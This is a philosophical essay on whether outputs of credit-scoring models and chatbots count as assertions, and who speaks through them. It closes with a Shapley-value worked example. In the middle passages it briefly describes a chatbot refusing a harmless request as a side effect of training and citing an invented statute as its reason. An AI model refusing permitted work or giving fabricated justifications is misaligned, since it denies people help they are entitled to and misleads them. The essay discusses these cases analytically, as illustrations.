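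The argument proves that a designer's intentions don't determine what a trained network responds to, and that a secret intention doesn't determine what anybody has told the users. Alfred can still hold that designers speak through the labels they openly attach. A reader then has to check both what the label says and what the network responds to, because the two may not match. If the bank that retrained its system on cost kept the old label, "high risk of default", it would be telling the people with only late payments something false by its own standard, since their default rate is below 30%.

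### What the designers didn't know

A more serious difficulty for Alfred is that the designers of a trained system don't know what most of its outputs will be. On the intention-based view, people who assert something intend an audience to believe that particular thing, and nobody can intend this about a claim they have never considered. If the designers never considered the claim that Lucie's risk is 40%, it seems they can't have asserted it.

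Nickel supports this argument by comparing simple devices with route-planning software. The designer of a thermometer intends every reading to match the temperature, so if she knows the temperature, she can predict the reading without looking. The same is true of a sign that counts cars and displays "You are our (nth) drive-thru customer" to each driver. By contrast, Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that include, at step 110, a roundabout on the way to Volgograd Street. Perhaps no person had ever considered those directions before the software produced them, and nobody can trace their content directly to an engineer.

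The thermometer's designer also doesn't know who will use it or how warm they will be, but she knows the rule that leads from temperature to reading. Similarly, the designers of the four-group loan model have never heard of Lucie, but once they have fitted the model, they can read the whole rule from four rows of a table.

SmartCredit's designers can't survey its rule like this. Even if each of the 100,000 or so integers in a file could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^100,000 possible files, a number with about 30,000 digits. But the designers do know that the output will be a score between 1 and 1000, and they can decide in advance how people should read each part of that range. A chatbot's designers can't list the possible outputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, nobody could review the rest. The argument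 from ignorance is therefore weak for the four-group model, stronger for SmartCredit and strongest for a chatbot.

A good reply to this is that people can commit themselves to things without knowing the details. Someone who signs a blank cheque is committed to whatever amount the payee fills in, even one they never thought of. A company can make statements through a spokesperson that its directors haven't seen beforehand. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives everyday examples of acting through someone else, including a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson and a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent. The jurors know what their foreperson will say. A landlord who has only told the agent to get a good price may not know the terms in advance, but is still the seller.

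Similarly, the bank can intend people to believe whatever figure the screen shows, and make that intention obvious, without intending anything specific about Lucie and 40%.

This reply fits Marsili's view that asserting is a matter of commitment better than it fits some other theories, because a blank cheque creates a debt whether or not anyone is convinced. On that view, the bank's policy can supply the commitment while the screen explicitly presents the figure as true.

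If asserting something requires an intention to convince, a general endorsement of a source may not be enough to assert each thing it says. Someone who says that everything in an encyclopaedia is true has made one sweeping claim. They will look foolish if the entry on tungsten is wrong, but most people would hesitate to say that they had told anyone the melting point of tungsten. The bank comes closer to telling Lucie something, because it arranges for the figure to appear under its own name in reply to her application.

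The reply also requires that somebody adopted the policy, usually the deployer. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes a related difficulty, the "Moral Proxy Problem", which is that it is often unclear whom a system acts for. The paper contrasts "low-level agents", such as a system's users or the people it replaces, with "high-level agents", such as its designers, distributors or regulators. In Lucie's case, the software might be acting for the loan officer it replaced or for the people who built it. But SmartCredit's designers may have told the bank only how well the scores performed in tests. The bank chose to use the scores, set the threshold and sent Lucie the result, so it is much more likely to be the speaker.

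### What the bank would be asserting

Even if the bank stands by whatever its model prints, it isn't clear what the bank has told Lucie. It might be asserting only that its model puts her risk at 40%, which is true as long as the program ran properly on the right file. It might be asserting that her risk *is* 40%, or even that she will default.

The bank can't sensibly be asserting that she will default. It would have to make the same claim about all 100 past applicants with both problems, and 60 of them repaid. It also doesn't need the claim, since its threshold excludes many people it expects to repay. The designers of SkinVision would likewise be unwise to assert that every mole scored at 73% is malignant, because 27% of those moles are harmless if the scores are calibrated.

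We can decide between the two remaining claims by considering what the bank would have to take back. Suppose it learns that Lucie has been in the same job for five years, which would lower its estimate of her risk to 20%. The original model's output is still 40%, but the bank can no longer offer that as its best estimate. If the bank had told Lucie that her risk was too high, and after seeing her employment contract said it had only reported the model's output, it would be changing its claim, because the output is a reason to refuse her only if the bank treats it as an estimate of her risk.

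However, someone can use a figure without asserting it, as when a doctor relies on a thermometer without telling anyone the reading. If the bank writes only that it uses a scoring model and that Lucie did not meet its threshold, it has asserted something about the model but has also relied on a further claim about her that it has not stated. She can ask whether the bank accepts that claim, and the bank should be able to tell her.

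The refusal itself, "Your application has been declined", is a declaration rather than an assertion. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes declarations, which are things people bring about by saying them, as when someone names a child at a baptism. The refusal may be unfair, but it can't be false in the way a claim about Lucie's risk can. It is the bank's refusal, because the bank is declining to lend its money.

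### Speaking by proxy

A proxy assertion is one that a party makes through another person or a device. Nickel, who was the first to apply the idea to machines, splits the author's role in two. One part is supplying a message's content and form. The other is giving it force, which is what somebody does with the message, such as stating, asking or promising. A telephone only transmits messages, but a route-planning program combines information from several sources to compose new messages, so Nickel counts the program as a source of their content and form. Nickel traces their force to whoever bears ultimate responsibility, which may be a person, a company or "nobody at all".

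In Nickel's model, a father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to be able to talk to a shopkeeper, but she doesn't need to be able to run her own affairs. If anyone asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer.

Bart is what lawyers call the principal, the person on whose behalf a proxy acts. Principals sometimes have a motive to deny that role. Nickel imagines an airline ticket system that hasn't accounted for recent price rises. The company using it claims that the day's agreements aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. This is a commercial version of the argument from ignorance, and it implies that nobody is responsible for what the system told customers. Nickel expects legal and institutional norms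 to settle part of the matter, and courts have begun to do so. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court rejected a medical practice's defence that its chatbot was a third party.

Supporters of the proxy view differ on whom a system speaks for. In a passage that Löhr quotes, Green and Michel hold that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them. But they also discuss a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and implicitly endorses its output. A driver with a complaint would surely take it to the department. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, Arora's version of the view is broad enough to include talking clocks and thermometers.

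Williams and Bayne object that ordinary conversations with chatbots have no clear principal. Nobody stands behind a general-purpose chatbot's answer about medieval history in the way that Bart stands behind Lisa. The police department is a better candidate for a principal because it has endorsed all of its system's outputs in advance, but few chatbot conversations have such an endorsement. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that supporters of the proxy view may be content with this narrower scope. The objection doesn't refute the view, but anyone who calls an output a proxy assertion has to show first that someone endorsed it.

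Williams and Bayne also object to the idea that a machine can be the right sort of proxy. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, but they distinguish two cases called proxy assertion. Someone who reads out a script for another person is only a channel and asserts nothing. A spokesperson with more freedom to interpret the principal may be making her own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can hold it against her if she is wrong. Williams and Bayne argue that a chatbot does too much to count as a script-reader. But if supporters of the proxy view treat it as a free spokesperson, they have to show that it understands what it produces and has the other mental capacities a speaker needs, a requirement the proxy view was supposed to remove.

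Another possibility is that a device selects the content of a commitment without understanding anything, provided that somebody took on the commitment in advance. Suppose someone signs a promise to pay £100 for every spot that a die shows. If it shows a four, the signer owes £400, although nobody chose the number beforehand and the die has no opinion about what the signer believes. Lucie's score fits this pattern quite well, since the fitted weights and her file select the figure and the bank has agreed to go by it. "Proxy" is then a slightly misleading word, because it suggests a helper like Lisa who can talk for herself.

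### When nobody stands behind it

Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions but not for conversation. The example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary future Amazon assistant that runs the kitchen, keeps its owner company and goes on learning after purchase. The manual warns buyers not to expect it to get everything right immediately. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology, because your contract is with Amazon. But if it tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or doesn't turn the oven on at six as you asked, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. Its engineers couldn't have controlled or predicted the particular output, and the device isn't defective, because it learns by making mistakes.

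Löhr argues that somebody ought to be responsible, because assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a friend about a bank's Sunday opening hours owes the truth to that friend, not to the public in general. If Amazon doesn't owe you the truth about the weather, and the assistant can't owe anybody anything, the result is what Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. Either we extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which Löhr finds more attractive, or we conclude that they don't really speak, which Löhr thinks would leave us without any language to describe what they do.

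Amazon's lack of control is a weak excuse, though. Someone who signs a blank cheque gives up control over the amount but is still bound by it. If Amazon had promised to stand by everything the assistant told users, it would owe them an apology for the wrong weather report, however unpredictable the network was. Amazon is excused in the story because it declines, in the manual, to vouch for particular statements. It could close much of the gap between what the assistant says and what Amazon says by changing the manual.

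If nobody vouches for a sentence, the simplest conclusion, which Nickel allows for, is that nobody has asserted it. This is less mysterious than Löhr suggests. People can say that a chatbot produced a sentence, just as they can say that a monkey typed one, and then check whether it's true. But Löhr has noticed something real about users. An owner who relied on a false statement wants somebody to answer for it, and a warranty against defective products doesn't provide that.

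*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) draws the stricter conclusion that machine "assertions" justify belief only where somebody accepts responsibility for them. It also warns against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. The warning is good, but the condition on belief seems too strong for a system with a known record. The bank's 1,000 loans are a reason to expect more defaults among borrowers like Lucie, whether or not anyone vouches for her score. The condition is more plausible when a chatbot answers on a subject where nobody has measured the chatbot's accuracy, because the reader then has neither a record nor a speaker to rely on.

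### Four questions to ask about an output

The arguments so far depend on different facts about an output, and it helps to ask about them separately:

- Did anyone choose this content?
- Could they foresee it?
- Did they mean people to recognise it as theirs?
- Do they stand behind it?

The number of yes answers doesn't determine who said something. Grice's schemer chose where to put the handkerchief and foresaw what the detective would think, but told him nothing. The person who signed the promise about the die neither chose nor foresaw the four, but still owes £400. Choice and foresight are useful mainly as evidence about the last two questions, since people are more likely to own up to content they chose.

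The question about recognition matters most if assertion requires an intention to convince, and the question about standing behind the output matters most if assertion requires commitment. If both answers are yes, there is a good case on either view that somebody has asserted the content. If both are no, neither the designers nor the deployer has asserted it. If the answers differ, whether anyone has asserted it depends on which view of assertion is right.

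The table applies the questions to five outputs that a bank's customers might see. A trained refusal here means a chatbot's refusal of a request, such as one for help forging a payslip. Its designers train it to refuse by rewarding refusals, but they don't write the sentences.

| Output | Did anyone choose it? | Could they foresee it? | Did they mean people to recognise it as theirs? | Do they stand behind it? |
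|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error message: "Your card has expired" | Yes, word for word | Yes | Yes, as the bank's | Yes |
| Worded label: "High risk", for any figure of 30% or more | They chose the words and the cut-off, but not whom the label would apply to | Yes, given the figure | Yes, if the bank shows it as its own rating | The bank does, if it offers the label as its reason |
| Lucie's score: 40% | No, it came from fitting the model to the records | Yes with four groups, no with SmartCredit | Yes, if the bank presents it as its own estimate | The bank may; the designers may vouch only for the model's general performance |
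| Trained refusal | They chose the aim but not the wording | Roughly | Often unclear, especially if the reply says "I" | Probably for the kind of refusal they aimed at, but not for every reason given |
| Freely generated sentence | No | Only that there would be some fluent reply | It depends on where the sentence appears | Only if somebody has adopted such replies |

As with "Hello World", a programmer wrote the error message, but the program prints it only when a condition is met. The label is nearly as clear a case, though its wording is a better guide to what the bank is telling people than to what the network detects. Lucie's score is not evidence that the designers think badly of her, since they may have no opinion of her. But if the bank gives her the figure as its own estimate, the bank is telling her that her risk is 40%.

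The parts of a trained refusal usually need to be judged separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to forge a payslip and cites a particular section of a statute as the reason. The designers wanted it to refuse such requests, and documents setting out their aims may confirm this. But nobody chose the legal reason, and the statute may not exist. The same training might also lead the chatbot to refuse, in exactly the same words, a harmless request for help reading a payslip. That refusal would be a side effect of the training, not evidence of the designers' policy.

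For a freely generated sentence, the setting can matter more than the words. If a general-purpose chatbot tells someone that Lucie's bank waives its arrangement fee for first-time buyers, and the chatbot's makers have warned users not to rely on its answers, probably nobody has asserted this, and certainly not the bank. If the bank puts a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about fees, and that chatbot says the same thing, the bank intends customers to take the answer as the bank's. The bank may not have decided whether to stand behind every answer. But if it honours the ones that bring in business and disowns the ones that cost it money, it is doing what Nickel's ticket company did.

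## Testing whether the system itself said it

Suppose Lucie reads in a general-purpose chatbot's answer that her bank waives its arrangement fee. If neither the bank nor the chatbot's makers stand behind the answer, perhaps the chatbot itself has asserted it. The same could in principle be true of Lucie's 40% if the bank refuses to stand behind it, though few people would think a four-row table had asserted anything.

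### What chatbots can do and scores can't

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the possibility seriously for chatbots. First, people keep using chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and writing stories. Researchers who complain that a chatbot has hallucinated assume that it presented a falsehood as a fact, and they worry much less about falsehoods in a story they asked for. Third, people expect anyone who asserts something to defend it with reasons when challenged and to take it back if it proves unfounded. Chatbots do this fairly well. If Lucie replies that the bank's website lists the fee, the chatbot will probably apologise and correct itself.

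The loan model shares only the first of these features. Fitting matched its outputs to default rates, so it has the function of describing something. But every output is a percentage, and if Lucie objects to hers, running the model again will only produce 40% again. Most philosophers in this debate write about language models, and their conclusions apply to scores only where their arguments don't depend on conversation.

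Behaving like a speaker isn't enough, as Williams and Bayne accept. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but asserts nothing. Ants that happen to trace the same words in the sand don't even say them, because they have no intention to speak.

In the early 2020s, the best-known objection was that chatbots lack this too. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns to predict the messages and tries to impersonate one of the correspondents (retold by Reynolds). They argued that its replies have no connection with what the islanders are discussing, because it can't observe either island. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied similar reasoning to large language models, arguing that these models string words together without communicative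 intent and that readers "impute meaning where there is none" (quoted in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, 2023). They were writing before ChatGPT, about models that mostly just continued a text.

Reynolds reports that Attah (2025) rejects both premises of the argument, and that Grindrod (2024) thinks linguistic practice can determine what a system's words mean even if nothing determines what it thinks. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* still defends the conclusion, as its title shows. We don't need to settle this dispute to ask who, if anyone, asserted a chatbot's sentence. The sentence could mean something without anyone having asserted it, like a line of *Hamlet* that a monkey happens to type.

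### Whether a machine can answer for a claim

More recent opponents often ask whether a machine can be answerable for what it produces, rather than whether it has intentions. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the people it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. A language model that has only learned to continue texts fails the first requirement. Models with further training for accuracy may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

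A sanction here is mainly a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain the account, people can sanction a speaker if they keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's record, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to their judgements, but it is unclear whether anything can be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. Its users keep track of its record and it responds to them, but it still doesn't seem to be asserting anything, because it has nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have something to lose.

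A credit model that the bank refits every year against new repayments is much like this thermometer, so their argument also counts against Lucie's score. It's less clear that the thermometer shows what chatbots lack. Unlike a chatbot, it can't give reasons or withdraw a reading, and that may be why people hesitate to call it a speaker. Also, a dying man who tells a nurse where he hid his will has made an assertion, even if no loss of credibility could hurt him now. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that has interests, but they would then need to explain why interests matter to assertion even when they do nothing to keep a speaker honest.

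Sparrow et al. argue from moral responsibility to a conclusion about machines in general. One of their opening examples is a system that decides who gets a housing loan. They combine the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for anything with the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. On Brandom's theory, asserting is an action in which the speaker takes on a responsibility to justify the claim and to accept what follows from it. Someone who asserts that an object is made entirely of copper must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some of the consequences are practical, so a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what the words commit her to. If asserting means taking on responsibility, and machines can't have any, then machines can't assert. Sparrow et al. call this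 the testimony gap.

Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red, but whose squawk falls short of assertion. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something from a photocell. But the parrot has made no claim that anyone could ask it to give reasons for. For Sparrow et al., all machine outputs are like this until a person vouches for them, and that person remains responsible. If the claim proves false, "the machine said so" may excuse the person, but it doesn't justify the claim.

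The parrot is a good comparison for a score, because Lucie's 40% is a reliable response to two facts about her, but the model outputs nothing about what follows from it. A chatbot can produce many of the consequences of a claim, for instance that a red thing is coloured and isn't green. Sparrow et al. point out in a footnote that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red. Whether a model can do so depends on what it is connected to, since the software in a driverless car does stop at red lights. Few people would hold the car responsible if it failed to stop, so the argument has to rest on responsibility alone. Children are a problem for that argument, because a four-year-old who reports that the dog has been sick seems to have asserted something, although hardly anyone would hold her morally responsible for getting it wrong.

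*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models can't make assertions because they can't take part in a cooperative conversation. In such a conversation, each person takes the other's goal into account when deciding what to say, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help, and they say yes. If you then reply that you were only curious and wish them luck, you have broken something like an agreement. Discursive respect benefits the other person, so it would be unfair of them not to return it.

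If a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology. Almotahari concludes that language models have no discursive respect and can't converse cooperatively. They can't assert either, since assertion, in its central cases, passes on knowledge through cooperation.

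People feel free to close the tab because they already assume there's nobody there to offend, so the feeling is weak evidence that the assumption is right. Almotahari compares users who feel they ought to be polite to chatbots to players who feel uneasy about hurting a dog in a video game. But if feelings about machines can mislead people into being polite, they can also mislead people into thinking it's fine to close the tab.

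The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense. Conversations with very young children aren't cooperative in the required way, so the four-year-old asserts something only in the everyday sense. Language models may still pass on knowledge, as reliable clocks and monkey calls do.

Some of these verdicts are likely to last longer than others. Almotahari would accept a language model as a cooperative speaker if disrespect could harm it as it harms people, and Butlin and Viebahn's objection would not apply to a system with interests. Sparrow et al. see a more fundamental obstacle. They think it makes sense to speak of remorse only in beings whose faces and bodies can show it, and that nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry.

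### Assertion in a weaker sense

When an airport employee announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, the employee asserts something. If a computer makes the same announcement, passengers learn the same thing in the same way. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) use this case to argue for a category between assertion and mere output, which they call quasi-assertion or quasi-testimony. An output belongs to this category if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that resembles testimony closely enough, and if it conforms to a norm like those that govern testimony. The computer's announcement qualifies because the computer's designers expect passengers to hold it to the same standard as an employee's.

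Freiman and Miller considered a stricter test, that a machine must be capable of insincerity. Some machines would pass it in a limited sense. An engineer told them that when a call centre's recording says "your call is third in line", the designers may have chosen the number to keep callers from hanging up. The airport's computer can't be insincere, but Freiman and Miller didn't think this was a good reason to treat its announcements differently from the employee's.

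Under their definition, whether Lucie's score is a quasi-assertion depends on how people present it, not on anything the model does. "Your risk of default is 40%" on the bank's website resembles testimony, but the same figure in a spreadsheet column does not, even though the same model produced both.

Sanford Goldberg objects that instruments and speakers offer different kinds of assurance. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but they haven't vouched for the reading of 38.2°C. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that very claim. Freiman and Miller reply that human testifiers don't always vouch for what they report. In their example, a constable asks a paperboy how the constable's wife is, and the question and her answer are relayed through two other people. The boy who reports that she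 is fine vouches only for having passed the message on correctly. But the wife did vouch for the claim, while nobody at the start of the process that produced Lucie's 40% vouched for that figure.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, later proposed a separate category for conversational systems. AI-testimony has three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the audience can infer one from it.
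- An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it is like receiving testimony from a person.

In one of Freiman's examples, a virtual assistant could report that people had received 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid vaccine by 21 June 2021. No human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it. A recorded station announcement fails the second condition, but an announcement that an algorithm composes from the day's train times could meet it.

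Companies can make a chatbot seem more like a person. Freiman mentions chatbots whose answers appear slowly, as if someone were typing, and others that use emojis or have animated faces. Freiman doesn't claim that such features are enough for real assertion. If they were, a company could create a speaker by adjusting the speed of the text. Freiman uses "AI-testimony" to name one way people acquire knowledge, and refers questions about intention, trust and blame back to the people behind the technology. The category describes Lucie's position when she reads the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't establish that anyone said it.

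Williams and Bayne look for a compromise in how children learn to assert. They think that proto-assertion must exist and that some chatbots are capable of it. This category can include the four-year-old, but it is hard to extend to the loan model, which has none of the conversational abilities that invite comparison between chatbots and children.

### Chatbots as characters in a game

Another possibility is that people only pretend that chatbots speak. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by turning people's remarks back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking in a normal person. Mallory doubts this. If she had believed that DOCTOR was a person,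 she would have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. She was more likely absorbed in a fiction, much as a theatregoer can cry over a character without believing that anyone has died, and wanted some privacy.

Mallory relies on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what players should imagine. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, Mallory argues that although a chatbot's text is literally meaningless, it serves as a prop that makes it true within the user's game that a character has said something.

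Such games can be about the real world. Someone may explain where Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, and the listener imagines Italy as a boot to locate a real town. A person who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" likewise uses a fiction to pass on information about a real cinema. Whether to believe that information depends on how the system works and where its data come from. Mallory applies the same account to pocket calculators, so it would presumably cover Lucie's score too.

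*What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant, 2025) reaches a similar view of chatbots by asking what a language model is a model of. Ruyant argues that what a model represents depends on norms for using it, which its makers can establish. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, because it is still a map of Lisbon. The makers of a language model train it on filtered texts, then adjust it to produce replies that human raters would approve of. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate texts, not the world those texts describe. The chatbot's answer to Lucie is therefore a sample of how an appropriate conversation about fees might go, and she can use it as a prop for imagining one.

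Ruyant thinks that a model trained on data about molecules represents molecules. By the same reasoning, the loan model represents borrowers, since its designers fitted it to repayment records. Lucie's 40% is therefore not part of a fiction, unlike a chatbot's text. Ruyant also notes that people can make a chatbot's fictional text real by adopting it, much as engineers make an imagined bridge real by building it. An employee who sends a generated email, for example, becomes its author in the sense that matters.

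An obvious objection is that Lucie isn't playing a game. She wants to know whether she has to pay a fee. Mallory can reply that Lucie plays in order to find out, but then people who add 58 and 67 on a calculator would also be playing, and they don't seem to be pretending anything. Mallory thinks that if users aren't pretending, they are under a mass delusion, because they treat literally meaningless text as meaningful. But if the conventions of English give the sentence a meaning regardless of what produced it, Lucie can understand it and consider whether to believe it without pretending or being deluded.

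Fictionalism is also less useful when users don't know they are engaging with a fiction. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter may sincerely believe it is a person. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that the view doesn't resolve the ethical concerns about chatbots that appear to worry about their users. Jonathan Birch holds that the characters chatbots play are projections in the user's mind. But Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, point out that these characters at least appear to have stable dispositions, which is one reason to ask whether they have beliefs and intentions of their own. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, complain that it is unclear what accounts of chatbots as role-players predict. Until supporters of these accounts say what behaviour would count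 against them, the accounts will be hard to tell apart from the view that the system has a mind.

### Taking chatbots at their word

Cappelen and Dever think some AI systems may really speak. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they suggested that a pocket calculator doesn't, because an account of its circuits explains everything anyone wants to understand about it. People, by contrast, act in complicated ways that make sense only if others credit them with thoughts and meanings. Cappelen and Dever suggested that systems such as SmartCredit are more like people in this respect, though they didn't claim to have proved that any of them could perform speech acts. The four-group loan model is clearly like the calculator, since its table explains every output.

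Cappelen and Dever's later work is about language models and goes much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" which makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. They argue that observers make sense of a chatbot's behaviour as a whole by crediting it with beliefs and desires. They suspect that if the standard theories of assertion exclude chatbots, philosophers based those theories too closely on human beings.

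Other philosophers had already weakened the requirements for human testimony. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches her class evolution accurately without believing it. Freiman and Miller report that Billy Wheeler asks, about this case, why an instrument can't testify if a testifier needn't believe what she says. They also discuss Christopher Green, who argues that two beliefs have the same kind of basis if they have the same content and justification and the person forms them through the same ability and with the same experience. On Green's view, if what passengers learn from the employee is testimony, so is what they learn from the airport's computer.

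The example of the teacher gives Wheeler weaker support than the argument needs. She doesn't believe the lesson, but she could have believed it, and she decided to teach it anyway. Green's argument is about the hearer's belief, and two beliefs can be equally good even if only one of them came from someone who made a claim. Williams and Bayne object to Cappelen and Dever's earlier proposal for a different reason. They say somebody would have to produce the less human-centred theory of assertion and show that it was better than the existing ones, and Cappelen and Dever had done neither.

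Crediting chatbots with beliefs helps us make sense of what they say, but that doesn't show they have beliefs either, because readers make sense of Sherlock Holmes in the same way. Stability would be better evidence. Lucie could ask about the fee in ten different ways, and then ask for the total cost of her mortgage. If every answer assumed that the bank waives the fee, the chatbot would have something that worked like a belief about it. If the answer changed with her wording, the chatbot would have no belief to express. A chatbot might pass this test on some subjects and fail it on others, so the question of whether ChatGPT asserts things probably has no single answer.

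Petruzella argues from what users do, using Edward Craig's distinction, which Miranda Fricker developed, between an informant, who tells people things, and a mere source of information, from which people can work things out. People who argue with chatbots are treating them as informants, and Petruzella thinks this gives users obligations, including a duty to judge a chatbot's claims on the evidence and not dismiss a whole class of them in advance, as many people do with claims about a system's own inner states.

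But someone with an inconsistent practice can make it consistent in either direction. Lucie could decide to treat all of a chatbot's answers like instrument readings, and Petruzella accepts that this would remove the inconsistency. Evidence about users also can't show that a chatbot has asserted anything. Nor does the argument extend to the loan model, since people who dispute a credit score take their complaint to the bank.

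### Communication without a thinking sender

Esposito avoids much of this dispute by starting from the receiver. On the familiar picture of communication, a sender has a thought, puts it into words and so gets it into someone else's head. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose theory Esposito adopts, rejected this picture because thoughts never leave the minds that have them. He divided communication into three parts:

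1. Information is one possibility out of several. The bank might charge the fee or waive it.
2. An utterance presents the information in one way when other ways were available, for example in a letter or a chat window.
3. Understanding occurs when a receiver distinguishes the information from the utterance, and so recognises both that this is a message and what it is about.

Communication takes place only when the third part occurs, so a letter that nobody reads communicates nothing. The receiver also makes the information, because what is news to one reader may not be to another. Lucie learns from the chatbot's sentence that she may save some money. An employee who sets the bank's fees would learn nothing about the fee from it. At most, they would learn whether the chatbot had got it right.

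On this account, the receiver doesn't have to end up with the sender's thought. Luhmann counts even a misunderstanding as a kind of understanding, because the conversation can continue from it. Esposito extends this idea, suggesting that the sender may not need to have a thought at all. A user who treats a program's output as an utterance and gets information from it has taken part in communication, whether or not the program thinks. Esposito therefore prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence".

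The information still has to come from somewhere, since random text would be surprising but useless. Esposito argues that it comes from other people. A search engine, for example, ranks pages partly by the links that people have made between them for their own reasons. Lucie's 40% similarly depends on what 100 past borrowers did. When she reads it on the bank's website and takes it as a message about herself, communication occurs in Luhmann's sense. No communication occurs when one part of the bank's software passes the figure to another, which rejects her application, because nobody has understood anything.

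This makes it easy to explain how people learn from machines, which is useful to a sociologist who studies how information circulates, but it leaves out two things that Lucie needs. The first is a standard for what the message meant. If she takes the 40% to mean that she will miss two payments in every five, communication has still occurred, and we can explain her mistake only by looking at how the designers fitted the model, which the definition doesn't cover. The second is someone who owes her the truth. On Grice's account or Marsili's, a communication has a speaker whom the audience can question or blame. On Luhmann's, the receiver only has to treat something as an utterance, so even a person who mistook cracks in a rock for an inscription might count as receiving a communication.

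### Whose word it would be

If Cappelen and Dever are right, and the chatbot did assert that the bank waives its fee, then the assertion was the chatbot's own. Its designers trained it, but parents and teachers also train children, and when an adult gives a stranger the wrong directions, we don't think the adult's parents gave them. A system with its own beliefs could disagree with its designers or be mistaken about what they wanted. A stronger case for treating a chatbot as a speaker therefore gives us less reason to read its sentences as messages from the people who built it.

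A chatbot that could assert things might also speak for the bank, as the bank's employees do, but its answer would be the bank's statement only if the bank had adopted it. The bank could also adopt the output of a chatbot that couldn't assert anything. Proving that the chatbot meant what it said would therefore not help Lucie get the bank to waive her fee.

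## Reading an explanation computed from the model

Lucie asked her bank whether her low income, her late payments or the French film fans had lowered her score, and the bank couldn't tell her. Feature attribution, which credits part of a model's output to each input, is a widely used way to answer such questions. It might credit more of Lucie's 40% to late payments than to low income. Whether that would show that late payments were the bank's main reason for refusing her depends on how the method calculates these amounts.

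### Sharing out the points

Lucie's figure is 30 points higher than the 10% for an applicant with neither problem. If we add her late payments first, they contribute 15 points and her low income contributes the other 15. If we add her low income first, it contributes only 5 points and the late payments contribute 25. The order matters because having both problems adds 10 extra points, which nothing in the model assigns to either one.

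The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this kind in 1953, for players who earn a sum together and want to divide it fairly. His solution was to take every order in which the players could join the group, work out how much each adds on joining, and average the results. For a model, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S count. The sum runs over every such set. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½:

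- Late payments: ½(25 − 10) + ½(40 − 15) = 20 points
- Low income: ½(15 − 10) + ½(40 − 25) = 10 points

The amounts add up to 30, and each input has received half of the 10 points that neither produces alone.

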